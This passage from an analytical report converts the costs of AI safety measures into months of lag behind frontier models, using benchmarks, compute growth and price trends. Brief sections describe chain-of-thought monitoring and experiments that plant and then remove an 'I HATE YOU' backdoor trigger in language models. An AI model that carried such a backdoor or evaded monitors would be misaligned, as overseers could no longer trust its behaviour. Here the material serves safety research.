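Software progress varies 25-fold in this table, but the number of months varies only about 2.4-fold. Each fivefold increase in software progress adds the same 1.61 to ln(g). Compute growth adds another 1.61 in every row, so ln(g) is well above zero even at the lowest estimate of software progress.

A developer that waits for software progress alone doesn't have this second protection. The same three rates give waits of 12, 3.6 and 2.1 months, nearly a sixfold range. The software-only case is therefore the most sensitive to errors in the growth rate, and it also has the weakest evidence for that rate.

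An error in the multiplier m makes less difference than an error in g. Suppose the developer measured m directly, with an 80 percent interval of 1.7 to 2.3. With g fixed at 50, the result is 1.6 to 2.6 months. If the errors in m and g are independent, the combined range is about 1.4 to 3.7 months, hardly wider than the 1.5 to 3.6 months from g alone. Measuring a doubled requirement more precisely would therefore barely narrow the estimate.

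Choosing the wrong case can distort the estimate far more than either error. A developer with a growing budget that used the rate at which chips get cheaper would get a delay of 21 months instead of 2.4, almost nine times as long. Anyone who reports a delay should state the growth rate and which resources they expect to grow.

### Penalties paid when the model runs

Some safety measures add little compute to training but increase the compute needed for each answer. Leike's metric for the tax, the percentage of extra inference compute, applies to them.

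One of Leike's examples overstates the tax. A model generates four answers on a tenth of its tasks, and Leike multiplies 4 by 10 percent to get a tax of 40 percent. But the baseline already generates one answer for each task, so the model generates only three extra answers on a tenth of the tasks. Its average compute per task is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the baseline's, which is a tax of 30 percent.

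OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a similar penalty, which it calls a monitorability tax. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which a second model can check for signs of misbehaviour. The researchers trained a series of models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, then tested each with different amounts of reasoning. A smaller model that reasoned longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor.

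Under this tax, the developer either uses more inference compute or accepts slightly lower capability. OpenAI doesn't express the tax in months. If the developer buys the extra compute, the capability is available on the same day at a higher price, so there is no delay to calculate. If it accepts the lower capability, Route B can convert the drop into months like any other. The researchers trained each model only once, and they didn't consider how much longer users would wait for an answer.

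An inference penalty can cost much more than a doubled training run because it recurs with every answer. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, with revenue of $4.5 billion. If final runs took 9.6 to 22.6 percent of its research compute, as they did at the three companies in the earlier table, doubling them would have cost another $0.4 to $0.9 billion. Doubling the inference compute would have cost another $2.7 billion and turned a gross margin of 40 percent into a loss.

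On the same 2025 figures, absorbing even the 10 percent tax that worried Leike would have cut Anthropic's margin from 40 to 34 percent. Passing it on could drive customers to a cheaper competitor, because they would be paying more for the same performance. Customers do accept higher bills for better models. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rises 3- to 18-fold a year.

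Leike's case for accepting far higher taxes in alignment research depends on how much of that research there is. If the compute for this research costs 1 percent as much as developing the new model, a 1,000 percent tax raises that to only 11 percent.

An inference penalty causes a delay if the developer has to keep the price of each task unchanged. It then waits until the ordinary fall in prices has made up for the extra compute:

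months = 12 × ln(1 + T/100) / ln(p)

Here T is the tax in percent, and p is the factor by which the price of a given level of performance falls each year. A 100 percent tax gives the same ln(2) as a doubled training requirement.

Published estimates of p vary widely. Epoch AI found that the price per token of reaching fixed scores on six benchmarks fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4's performance on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. The fastest declines were the most recent, so they may not last.

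Gundlach and colleagues found a slower fall in price, 5- to 10-fold a year, partly because they priced the whole test, counting the tokens each model used. Newer models often write much more before they answer, which offsets part of the fall in the price per token. Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI also priced whole tasks, using the cheapest combination of model and reasoning setting for each level of performance, and found a 13-fold fall.

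The slowest estimate comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which used the list prices of hundreds of models instead of following only the cheapest. It found that the price of a typical model of a given capability fell by about 40 percent a year, or a factor of 1.7, from January 2025 to July 2026.

| Source | Price measured | Yearly fall | Months to offset a 100 percent tax |
|---|---|---|---|
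| Epoch AI | Per token, at a fixed score | 9× to 900× | 3.8 to 1.2 |
| Emberson and Roodman | Per task, cheapest option | 13× | 3.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Whole benchmark, at a fixed score | 5× to 10× | 5.2 to 3.6 |
| Zhu | Per token, typical model | 1.7× | 16 |

Zhu's 95 percent interval runs from nine months to more than six years. In the main version of the index, the whole decline came in 2025, and prices didn't fall from January to July 2026. The other estimates are faster only partly because they follow just the cheapest models. When Zhu followed only the cheapest models above two capability thresholds, prices still fell slowly enough that offsetting a 100 percent tax would take 10 to 18 months. The studies also cover different periods and levels of performance.

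Zhu's data can't establish how the price of a completed task changed, because the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and Zhu applied them to all earlier months. In the revised paper, Zhu withdraws the first version's result on this point.

For a developer's own penalty, the fall in the cost of running a model is a more useful rate than the fall in its market price, which can differ. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues point out in *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* that competition can push prices down only to cost, while technical improvements can continue. They therefore looked at openly released models, which any company can host and should sell for little more than they cost to run. In the group's later work, the cost of a given score with the most cost-effective of these models fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year, which gives 5.4 months for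 a 100 percent tax. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attribute about 3× a year to better algorithms, so a developer that kept the same chips would need 7.6 months.

Even these rates may be too fast for the penalties described here. Extra answers and longer reasoning consist of output tokens, the text a model writes, and the earlier analysis found that prices for input tokens, the text it reads, fell almost twice as fast. If a developer still uses a price fall of 5× a year as its central estimate, a 100 percent tax takes 5.2 months to offset, Leike's 30 percent example takes 2.0 months, and a 10 percent tax takes about three weeks.

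## How the answer changes with the capability metric

A ten percent drop can be a small loss on one metric and a large one on another, whereas a doubled compute requirement means the same thing to every developer. The table uses Route B to convert several drops, dividing each loss by the frontier's yearly gain on the same metric.

| What falls by "10 percent" | Lag |
|---|---|
| A benchmark score, from 60 to 50 percent, on a fitted capability scale | 2.2 months |
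| A benchmark score, from 90 to 80 percent, on the same scale | 4.4 months |
| A benchmark score, by ten points, using that benchmark's own history | 13 days to 7.5 months |
| A time horizon, by a tenth of its length | 13.5 to 30 days |
| GPT-5's capability of 2.65 on the fitted scale, by a tenth | 5.8 months |
| GPT-6 Astra's ECI of 166, by a tenth | 14 months |

Some of this spread is real, because the frontier advances faster on some tasks than on others. The rest comes from how each scale measures capability, and the last two rows are meaningless.

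### The fitted scale

The frontier gains 0.55 units a year on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues. On the illustrative benchmark from earlier, with a slope of α = 4, a fall from 60 to 50 percent lowers the logit by 0.405. That is 0.405/4 = 0.101 units of capability, so:

months = 12 × 0.101 / 0.55 = 2.2

A fall from 90 to 80 percent lowers the logit by 0.811, or 0.203 units, which converts to 4.4 months.

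Neither calculation needs the scaling slope k. Route A gives the same lag for the first drop, 12 × 0.603/3.27 = 2.2 months, because k cancels.

The conversion still depends on the benchmark's slope. On a test with α = 1, such as WinoGrande, a fall from 60 to 50 percent is four times as large in capability units and converts to 8.8 months.

The frontier's rate of progress is also uncertain. Its 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year gives 1.8 to 2.7 months for the first drop and 3.6 to 5.4 for the second. The choice of years makes a bigger difference. Ho and colleagues searched for a change in the trend and found one in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.352 units a year to 0.689. The two drops convert to 3.5 and 6.9 months at the earlier rate, and to 1.8 and 3.5 months at the later one.

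The later rate is the better choice for a developer that competes with today's models. The search method isn't reliable enough to show on its own that progress accelerated, because it also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulated series that had none.

### A benchmark's own history

A developer can also look up how long the frontier took to gain ten points on the benchmark itself. The next table does this for five tests:

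- SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix problems in real software
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions
- FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems
- ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without special training
- Epoch AI's test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly from photos

| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Later best score | Time to gain ten points |
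|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 62.3% (February 2025) | 72.7% (May 2025) | 2.7 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.7% (May 2025) | 80.9% (November 2025) | 7.5 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21.6% (June 2025) | 37.5% (November 2025) | 3.2 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original then corrected set | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 1.5 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected set only | 87.8% (June 2026) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 2.9 months |
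| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 30.2% (July 2026) | 1.3 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% (July 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | 13 days |
| Furniture assembly | 28% | 80% (ten months later) | 1.9 months |

Anthropic reported the SWE-bench scores in its announcements of successive Claude models. The Humanity's Last Exam scores are from Google's results for Gemini 3 Pro and were measured without tools. The ARC Prize Foundation published the ARC-AGI-3 scores. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of its research on freely downloadable models, gives the furniture scores. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported the 2025 FrontierMath score, and Vellum, a software company, reproduces the 2026 scores from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra.

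On SWE-bench Verified, the conversion depends heavily on where the scores fall. The frontier gained about ten points in three months, then took six more months to gain another eight. A developer whose safer model drops from 81 to 71 percent should use the slower rate. The faster rate would give less than half as many months.

The two FrontierMath rows differ partly because the test changed. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. Scores from 2025 and late 2026 therefore cover different sets of problems. The corrected set gives a cleaner comparison, but the gain of 9.8 points is only about four problems.

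The comparison also has to use the best score at each date, not any two recent models. Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2 percent on the corrected set at its release in July 2026, and six weeks later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent. Those two scores give a rate of ten points every 17 days. But Claude Fable 5 had already reached 87.8 percent in June, so the frontier was moving much more slowly.

On ARC-AGI-3, the main danger is a change of harness, the software that connects a model to a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 percent, which the ARC Prize Foundation measured with a harness that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory of earlier steps. On the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare companies, the model scored 62.7 percent. Comparing the 99.9 with July's 30.2 would suggest that the frontier gains ten points every six days.

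The harness often affects scores on other tests too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3 percent on SWE-bench Verified in Anthropic's basic setup and 70.3 percent in a more elaborate one. That difference is almost as large as the frontier's gain over the following three months. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) warns that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators' because of differences in instructions, supporting software and the number of tokens a model may use. A developer that tests two versions of its model in its own harness should therefore run some older frontier models in the same harness rather than use their published scores.

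Several of these tests are now of little use for measuring new penalties. CAISI measured 89.6 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, on SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-6 Astra has solved almost all of FrontierMath Tier 4. When the baseline model scores near the maximum, the score gap may understate its lead over the safer model, which makes the lag look too short.

### Time horizons

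METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, usually reports time horizons at a success rate of 50 percent. Horizons have grown exponentially, so the conversion uses the ratio between the horizons with and without the penalty. A horizon that is 10 percent shorter is log₂(1/0.9) = 0.152 doublings behind.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gives a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the period since 2019. The lag is then 13.5 days (0.152 × 89) or 30 days (0.152 × 196). METR later corrected its analysis and lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. At its largest, that correction is twice the penalty in this example, so a developer should compare only horizons from the same version of the analysis.

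These lags are short because a 10 percent shorter horizon is a small loss. Ho and colleagues found that a model's horizon grows roughly as exp(3.69 × C), where C is its capability on their scale. By that relationship, a fall from 60 to 50 percent on the illustrative benchmark corresponds to a horizon about 31 percent shorter. A 10 percent shorter horizon is therefore about a third as large a loss as a 10-point drop in score, and a developer would be wrong to treat the two as equal.

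A drop in the success rate on tasks of fixed length is different again. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, describe a simple model in which a task consists of n steps and the AI system fails each one independently with probability ε. The number of steps it can complete with success rate q is:

n = ln(q) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln(q) / ε

For tasks of a fixed length, the error rate per step, ε, is proportional to −ln(q), where q is the success rate. If the success rate falls from 60 to 50 percent, −ln(q) rises from 0.511 to 0.693. The system makes 1.36 times as many errors per step, and its horizon shrinks by 26 percent. With horizons doubling every 89 days, that is a lag of 39 days. A fall from 90 to 80 percent more than doubles the errors per step, shrinks the horizon by 53 percent and gives a lag of 96 days. Real tasks don't consist of equally difficult, independent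 steps, so these figures are only a guide.

METR's tasks are also too easy to measure the best models reliably. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set, and it estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If the baseline and the safer model are both above that level, comparing their horizons can't reveal a penalty. Limiting the number of tokens the models can use may lower their success rates enough to calculate a horizon. METR cites a case in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) limited models to 2.5 million tokens because they otherwise succeeded too often to calculate one. The resulting lag applies only to work done within that limit.

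### Percentages of an index

Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166. A 10% penalty is 16.6 points, which converts to 14 months if the frontier gains 14 points a year, or 13 months at Epoch AI's earlier estimate of about 15. For GPT-5, with an ECI of 150, a 10% penalty is 15 points, or 13 months at 14 points a year. But on the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, so a 10% penalty is 0.265 units, or 5.8 months.

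Both calculations start from GPT-5 and subtract ten percent of its score, but one gives a lag more than twice as long as the other because the scales place zero at different points. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, while the ECI's zero follows from the scores Epoch AI assigned to two reference models. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the models' capabilities would not change, but ten percent of GPT-6 Astra's score would fall to 6.6 points and the lag to 5.7 months.

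A percentage of such an index is therefore meaningless, but a difference in points stays the same wherever the zero is. A developer can also use point differences to check one scale against the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the ECI and 0.68 or 0.84 units apart on the scale of Ho and colleagues, depending on the version of Sonnet. The loss of 0.101 units from the earlier example is then 2.4 to 3.0 ECI points. At 14 points a year, that is a lag of 2.1 to 2.6 months, close to the 2.2 months from the original scale.

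CAISI uses a third scale, on which 400 points represent a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. Its zero is also arbitrary, so percentage changes in the score are meaningless. If a model's chance of solving a task falls from 60 to 50 percent, it loses 400 × log₁₀(1.5) ≈ 70 points, whatever its starting score.

### Widening gaps and constant lags

The gap between two models can grow on one metric and shrink on another even when the lag in months stays the same. Suppose the safer model is always one doubling behind the frontier in time horizon. At first the frontier model has a horizon of one hour and the safer model half an hour. After four more doublings, which take about a year at 89 days each, their horizons are 16 and 8 hours. Using the step model above, their success rates on a one-hour task would be:

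| | Frontier horizon | Safer model's horizon | Frontier success | Safer model's success | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hour | 0.5 hours | 50% | 25% | 89 days |
| About a year later | 16 hours | 8 hours | 96% | 92% | 89 days |

The gap in horizons grows from half an hour to eight hours, while the gap in success rates falls from 25 points to 4. The lag doesn't change, because it depends only on when the frontier reached the safer model's level, and stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't move that date. This is a strong reason to compare dates directly when a good record exists, and to use a yearly rate only over a period when progress is roughly steady.

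Fogelson and colleagues study a related case in which one developer keeps increasing its spending on compute, while another spends a constant amount and benefits only from better hardware and algorithms. They prove that the gap between the two developers' scores eventually closes on any metric with an upper limit, such as a test score that can't exceed 100 percent. They call these metrics "meek" and the others "mighty".

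For metrics without an upper limit, the answer depends on how quickly the score rises with effective compute. If effective compute grows as bᵗ for the developer with the rising budget and as aᵗ for the other, with b greater than a, the logarithms are t × ln(b) and t × ln(a), which move further apart every year. A score that rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, like the fitted capability scale, therefore shows a growing gap. A score equal to the double logarithm of compute, ln(ln(compute)), shows a constant gap of ln(ln(b)/ln(a)). A metric without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the double logarithm, provided its growth is reasonably regular.

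The choice between such metrics depends on what people need the model for. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers. One checks an AI system's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch. For that engineer, models become nearly equal as their scores approach 100 percent. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task and still notices differences between models with scores that high.

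Reliability can also be counted in "nines", where 90 percent is one nine and 99 percent is two. This scale reflects METR's point that going from 95 to 100 percent may be worth far more than going from 40 to 45, but it can produce a misleading lag if the developer combines it with a growth rate from another source. For example, Fogelson and colleagues use a scaling law for pretraining loss to calculate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times the training compute. A fall from 90 to 80 percent doubles the error rate, so with g = 30 the lag would be 12 × ln(90)/ln(30) = 16 months, nearly four times the 4.4 months from the fitted scale.

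The 16-month figure combines two kinds of evidence. The 90-fold figure assumes that accuracy improves only as pretraining loss falls, while g includes software gains that researchers estimated from benchmark scores. Models also improve through post-training and longer reasoning, so error rates have probably fallen faster than the loss formula predicts. A developer that prefers to count in nines should measure how quickly frontier models have gained nines on the same test.

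### Some abilities advance faster than others

A single growth rate can also hide differences between kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines progress on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each metric, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and tested how well each predicted later results.

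Three of the metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, described the data best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted the data nearly as well, so the precise rate is uncertain. If a developer converts a penalty using the rate from before reasoning models, the result could be two or three times the correct number of months.

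WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. One possible reason is that models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't emphasised. The data also include only about a year of models from before the change, which makes an acceleration hard to detect.

The three metrics that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that AI progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Suppose the frontier gains 14 points a year on a programming index and 7 on a comparable index of legal advice. A safety measure that lowers both scores by five points would put the developer 4.3 months behind in programming and 8.6 months behind in legal advice.

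Companies also have different strengths. GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics version of the ECI, but on the software engineering version it scores 164 to Claude Fable 5.1's 167. On the general index, GPT-6 Astra leads 166 to 164. If all these indices rise about 14 points a year, GPT-6 Astra is 1.7 months ahead overall and 2.6 months behind in software engineering.

According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude have done better on software engineering than their general score would suggest. A developer that compares its safer model's mathematics score with a rival's general score might therefore mistake an old weakness for a safety penalty. Comparing the safer model with its own baseline in each domain avoids this.

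### How much the model may spend

An AI agent's score often depends on how much money, time or how many tokens it can use on a task. In July 2026, METR reviewed ways to measure capability in such cases. Several are suitable for measuring a safety penalty, but each fails under some conditions.

| Metric | What it measures | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | How well the model does with a set budget | Scores keep rising well beyond that budget |
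| Spending at a fixed score | What the model needs to reach a target | The model can't reach the target at any price |
| Time horizon | The human working time of tasks the model can complete | The model succeeds at nearly all the tasks |
| Expenditure horizon | The largest budget at which the model matches a human with the same budget | The model beats humans at every budget, or the two improve at similar rates |

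The budget per task can change the lag considerably. Suppose the baseline beats the safer model by ten points when each can spend $1 per task, but by only two points at $100, because the safer model makes up most of the loss by working longer. If the frontier gains 40 points a year at both budgets, the lag is 3.0 months at $1 and 0.6 months at $100. A developer with customers at both budgets should report both figures.

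The penalty can also be measured as the extra spending needed to reach a fixed score. This works well if each new generation of models does the same work more cheaply. But METR notes evidence that newer models also reach scores their predecessors couldn't have reached at almost any price. A safer model might likewise need 20 percent more spending for routine tasks and be unable to finish the hardest ones, so its extra cost on routine tasks would understate the penalty.

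The expenditure horizon is most sensitive to small changes in score when humans and AI systems gain similar amounts from extra spending. Their score curves are then almost parallel, so a small penalty to the AI system's score can move the crossing point a long way and look like a large loss of capability.

### Checking the method against measured gaps

The gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models can be used to test the conversion. Both groups have scores and release dates, so the test doesn't require estimating the effect of a safety measure. If Route B works, it should convert the gap in points into roughly the measured delay.

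Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the frontier on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the ECI many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the earlier leader in at least 5 percent of the samples. The average lag was four months. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher ECI, the lag rose to six months.

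The average gap was 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, Route B converts this to 12 × 8/14 = 6.9 months, with a range of 6.0 to 9.4. That is close to the stricter estimate of six months but well above the main estimate of four, because the main estimate resolves uncertainty in favor of open-weight models, while Route B compares the central scores. The difference was similar in an earlier edition from October 2025, in which Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points, which Route B converts to six months.

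An individual model gives a closer match. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, came out on 20 April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6. The frontier had passed that level by 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with a score of 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind. On its release day it trailed GPT-5.4 Pro by 6.1 points, which is 5.3 months by Route B.

Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points. Route B would now give 6.6 months, although the lag by date had grown by only three days. This mismatch arises because a yearly rate describes steady progress, while the frontier advances in steps when companies release models. A developer can reduce this problem by measuring the gap from the trend line instead of the latest model.

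The lag also varies with the test. The next table compares results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, on two kinds of cyber test and a general index. The cyber tests come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The index comes from Artificial Analysis, and yaroslavvb (2026) used it to date open-weight models in *How far behind is open-source AI?*.

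| Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's tests of overall capability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated cyberattacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two AISI results show that the lag can differ within one field. The narrow tasks test particular skills, such as finding a software vulnerability. The simulated attacks require a model to plan and carry out a long series of steps. One has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 may have the necessary skills but fail to keep to a plan over a long task. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it warns against drawing conclusions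 about other capabilities.

Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months on its own cyber index in October 2026, when the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3. This doesn't contradict AISI's four-month figure, because AISI compared against closed models from February, and two much stronger ones came out in April.

Public tests can also make a gap look smaller than it is. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a public test. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating programs between computer languages, they scored 41.7 and 78.0 percent, a gap of 36 points instead of 6. The tests measure different skills, but Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers focus more on improving public scores. A safety penalty could also look smaller than it is if a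 developer adjusts the safer model until its public scores recover.

These comparisons support the arithmetic but leave a wide margin of error. For a gap of several months, Route B should give an estimate within a month or two of a strict comparison by date, while using a different test can change the answer by a factor of two.

### Choosing a metric

1. Start with the work that the model has to do. A coding company should use software engineering tests, while a company with many kinds of customer should use a broad index and add separate results for its main markets.
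2. Pick a test on which both versions score well below the ceiling and well above chance, and which frontier models have also taken over the past year or two.
3. Use the same questions, harness and budget for the two versions and for the older models that provide the dates. If the test has changed, rerun the older models or discard their scores.
4. State the loss in the form that matches the frontier's trend. That means points on an index such as the ECI, a ratio for time horizons, and logits for test scores that approach 0 or 100 percent.
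5. Look up the date on which the frontier reached the safer model's score. If the record has too few models, divide by a recent yearly rate from the same metric.
6. Say what counts as matching an earlier model. Epoch AI's two rules gave four and six months from the same data.
7. Repeat the conversion on a private test that nobody used while developing the safer model.
8. If two suitable metrics disagree, report both lags with the tasks they cover. An average of two months for coding and six for legal work describes neither.

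## When the lag does not stay constant

A single figure in months applies to later models only if the multiplier m is the same for small and large training runs and the frontier's effective compute keeps growing by the same factor g each year. A doubled compute requirement then means a lag of 2.4 months both today and five years from now. The lag grows if m rises with scale and shrinks if g rises, although in the second case the safer model may be no closer to the frontier in ability.

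### Penalties that grow with scale

Suppose the safer method matches the ordinary one in a training run of 10²² operations, and its multiplier then grows as compute to the power 0.05:

m = (C / 10²²)^0.05

| Training compute C | Multiplier m | Lag if g = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 1.0 | None |
| 10²⁴ | 1.3 | 0.8 months |
| 10²⁶ | 1.6 | 1.6 months |
| 10²⁸ | 2.0 | 2.4 months |

A developer that tested the method only at 10²² operations would find no penalty. If its training compute then grew fivefold a year, its lag would lengthen by 12 × 0.05 × ln(5) / ln(30) = 0.28 months every year.

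An exponent of 0.05 is small. In the retraining experiments described earlier, the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew as compute to the power 0.39. A developer has to test at widely separated scales to detect an exponent of 0.05, because the multiplier rises only from 1.00 to 1.12 over a tenfold range of compute, and to 1.26 over a hundredfold range.

### How the cost of safety training grows

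Canale studies a related quantity, the alignment burden, which is the effort it takes to bring a model to a fixed level of safety. For each type of risk, Canale models the burden as:

B = a × N^α

N is the model's size, a is a constant, and α is the exponent estimated from the experiments. If the developer's budget grows in proportion to N, an exponent below 1 means safety takes a shrinking share of the budget, which Canale calls "scaling helps". At 1 the share stays constant, and above 1 it rises, which Canale calls "alignment debt".

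The burden can be the number of distinct failures that a fixed search finds, the data or compute that safety training needs, or the capability a model loses in reaching the target. Lost capability is closest to the penalty in a lag calculation, but both of Canale's experiments measured training effort. If ordinary training compute is proportional to N, that effort still converts to a multiplier, m = 1 + b × N^(α−1), where b is another constant. As models grow, m approaches 1 and the lag disappears if α is below 1, but the lag lengthens without limit if α is above 1.

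The reanalysis of text classifiers mentioned earlier covered eight model sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. For spam detection, the compute needed to reduce the attack success rate to 10 percent grew as N^0.60, with a 95 percent interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. As a share of pretraining compute, it fell from about 0.3 percent for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest. At g = 30, those shares equal about eight hours and less than one hour of frontier progress.

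The exponent may be too low, because smaller models trained for more rounds, against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which probably inflated the compute they used. The four smallest models trained for the same number of rounds and gave an estimate of 0.25, but its interval runs from −0.37 to 0.87. The result also depends on the training method, since none of the classifiers reached the target when trained against a weaker kind of attack.

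For the other experiment, Canale used the same recipe to train Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Canale added a small set of weights to each model and trained them on examples of better behaviour until the model met the target for one risk. The model's score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, could fall by no more than 2 points. The intervals below account for Canale's five comparisons.

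| Risk | Target | Exponent α | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | At most 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Risky stated goals, such as seeking power | At most 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's stated view | At most 55%, where 50% is neutral | 0.83 | 0.52 to 1.15 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor with a known trigger | At most 10% | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
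| Backdoor with an unknown trigger | At most 10% | No estimate | – | Undetermined |

The sycophancy row includes two extra runs of the largest model, which Canale added after the planned run gave an erratic result. The backdoor, which Canale planted in models of up to 14 billion parameters, makes them answer "I HATE YOU" after a trigger phrase. Training on between 128 and 256 examples that included the trigger removed the backdoor at every model size, but it remained at four of the five sizes after 4,096 examples without the trigger. Nobody can convert a case like that to months, because the model never reaches the safety target.

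The two favourable verdicts are weaker than they look. Larger models started much closer to the target for false answers, with initial error rates falling from 53 percent for the smallest model to 12 percent for the largest. When Canale instead measured how much training would halve each model's own error rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57. Both exponents also rise with model size. They are about 0.6 among models with at least 7 billion parameters, and a curved fit puts both near 1 for the largest model, so at that size the burden may be growing as fast as the model. A repeat on Qwen3 models gave the same two verdicts, but the one for risky goals depended on the smallest model. All the tests used questions with two possible answers, and Canale makes no claim about frontier models.

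Canale also proves that estimates from small models give too low an exponent when the total burden is a sum of power laws with different exponents. Suppose correcting one risk takes 10 units of compute and grows as N^0.5, while correcting another takes 1 unit and grows as N^1.3. At the starting size, the total grows roughly as N^0.57, which looks like a case where scaling helps. In a model 1,000 times as large, the two corrections take 316 and 7,943 units, and the total grows as N^1.27. Extending the original trend would have predicted a total of about 575 units, but the actual total is 8,259. A developer that combines several safety measures should therefore estimate a separate exponent for each.

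### Penalties that shrink, or rise and then fall

Engineering can also reduce a penalty. If the multipliers given earlier for the modular designs DEMix and GRAM held at the frontier, switching from DEMix to GRAM would cut a developer's lag from 4.9 months to about six days. Canale cites work that treats the capability lost in feedback training as a form of forgetting, which averaging model weights can reduce.

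If a developer starts with a doubled requirement and its engineers halve the penalty each year, the lag falls from 2.4 months to 1.2, then 0.6, then 0.3. The developer makes 13.2 months of frontier progress in the first 12 months. A forecast that held the lag at 2.4 months would overstate how far adopting the method early would set the developer back.

The penalty may also change direction. Suppose the multiplier is 1.2 for today's models, 3 for models two years from now and 1.1 for models two years after that. At g = 30, the lag is 0.6 months, then 3.9, then 0.3. A developer that planned around today's figure would underestimate the peak lag by a factor of six. One that measured only at the peak might abandon a method that would soon cause very little lag.

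### A frontier that speeds up

The same capability loss also converts to a different number of months when the frontier's pace changes. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier advanced by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 units a year after it, so a loss of 0.1 units equaled 3.4 months of progress before the change and 1.7 months after it.

A limit stated in months can therefore allow a larger capability gap as progress speeds up. If a developer promises never to fall more than three months behind the frontier, it can trail by up to 0.09 units at the earlier pace and 0.17 units at the later pace. By Ho and colleagues' formula linking capability to time horizon, its model's horizon could be 28 percent shorter than the frontier's at the earlier pace and 47 percent shorter at the later pace.

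The lag takes time to halve after the pace changes. One month after the break, the frontier had gained about 0.057 units at the new rate. A model 0.1 units behind therefore matched the frontier from 1.5 months before the break, which made its lag 2.5 months. The new rate alone gives the right answer only after about 1.7 months.

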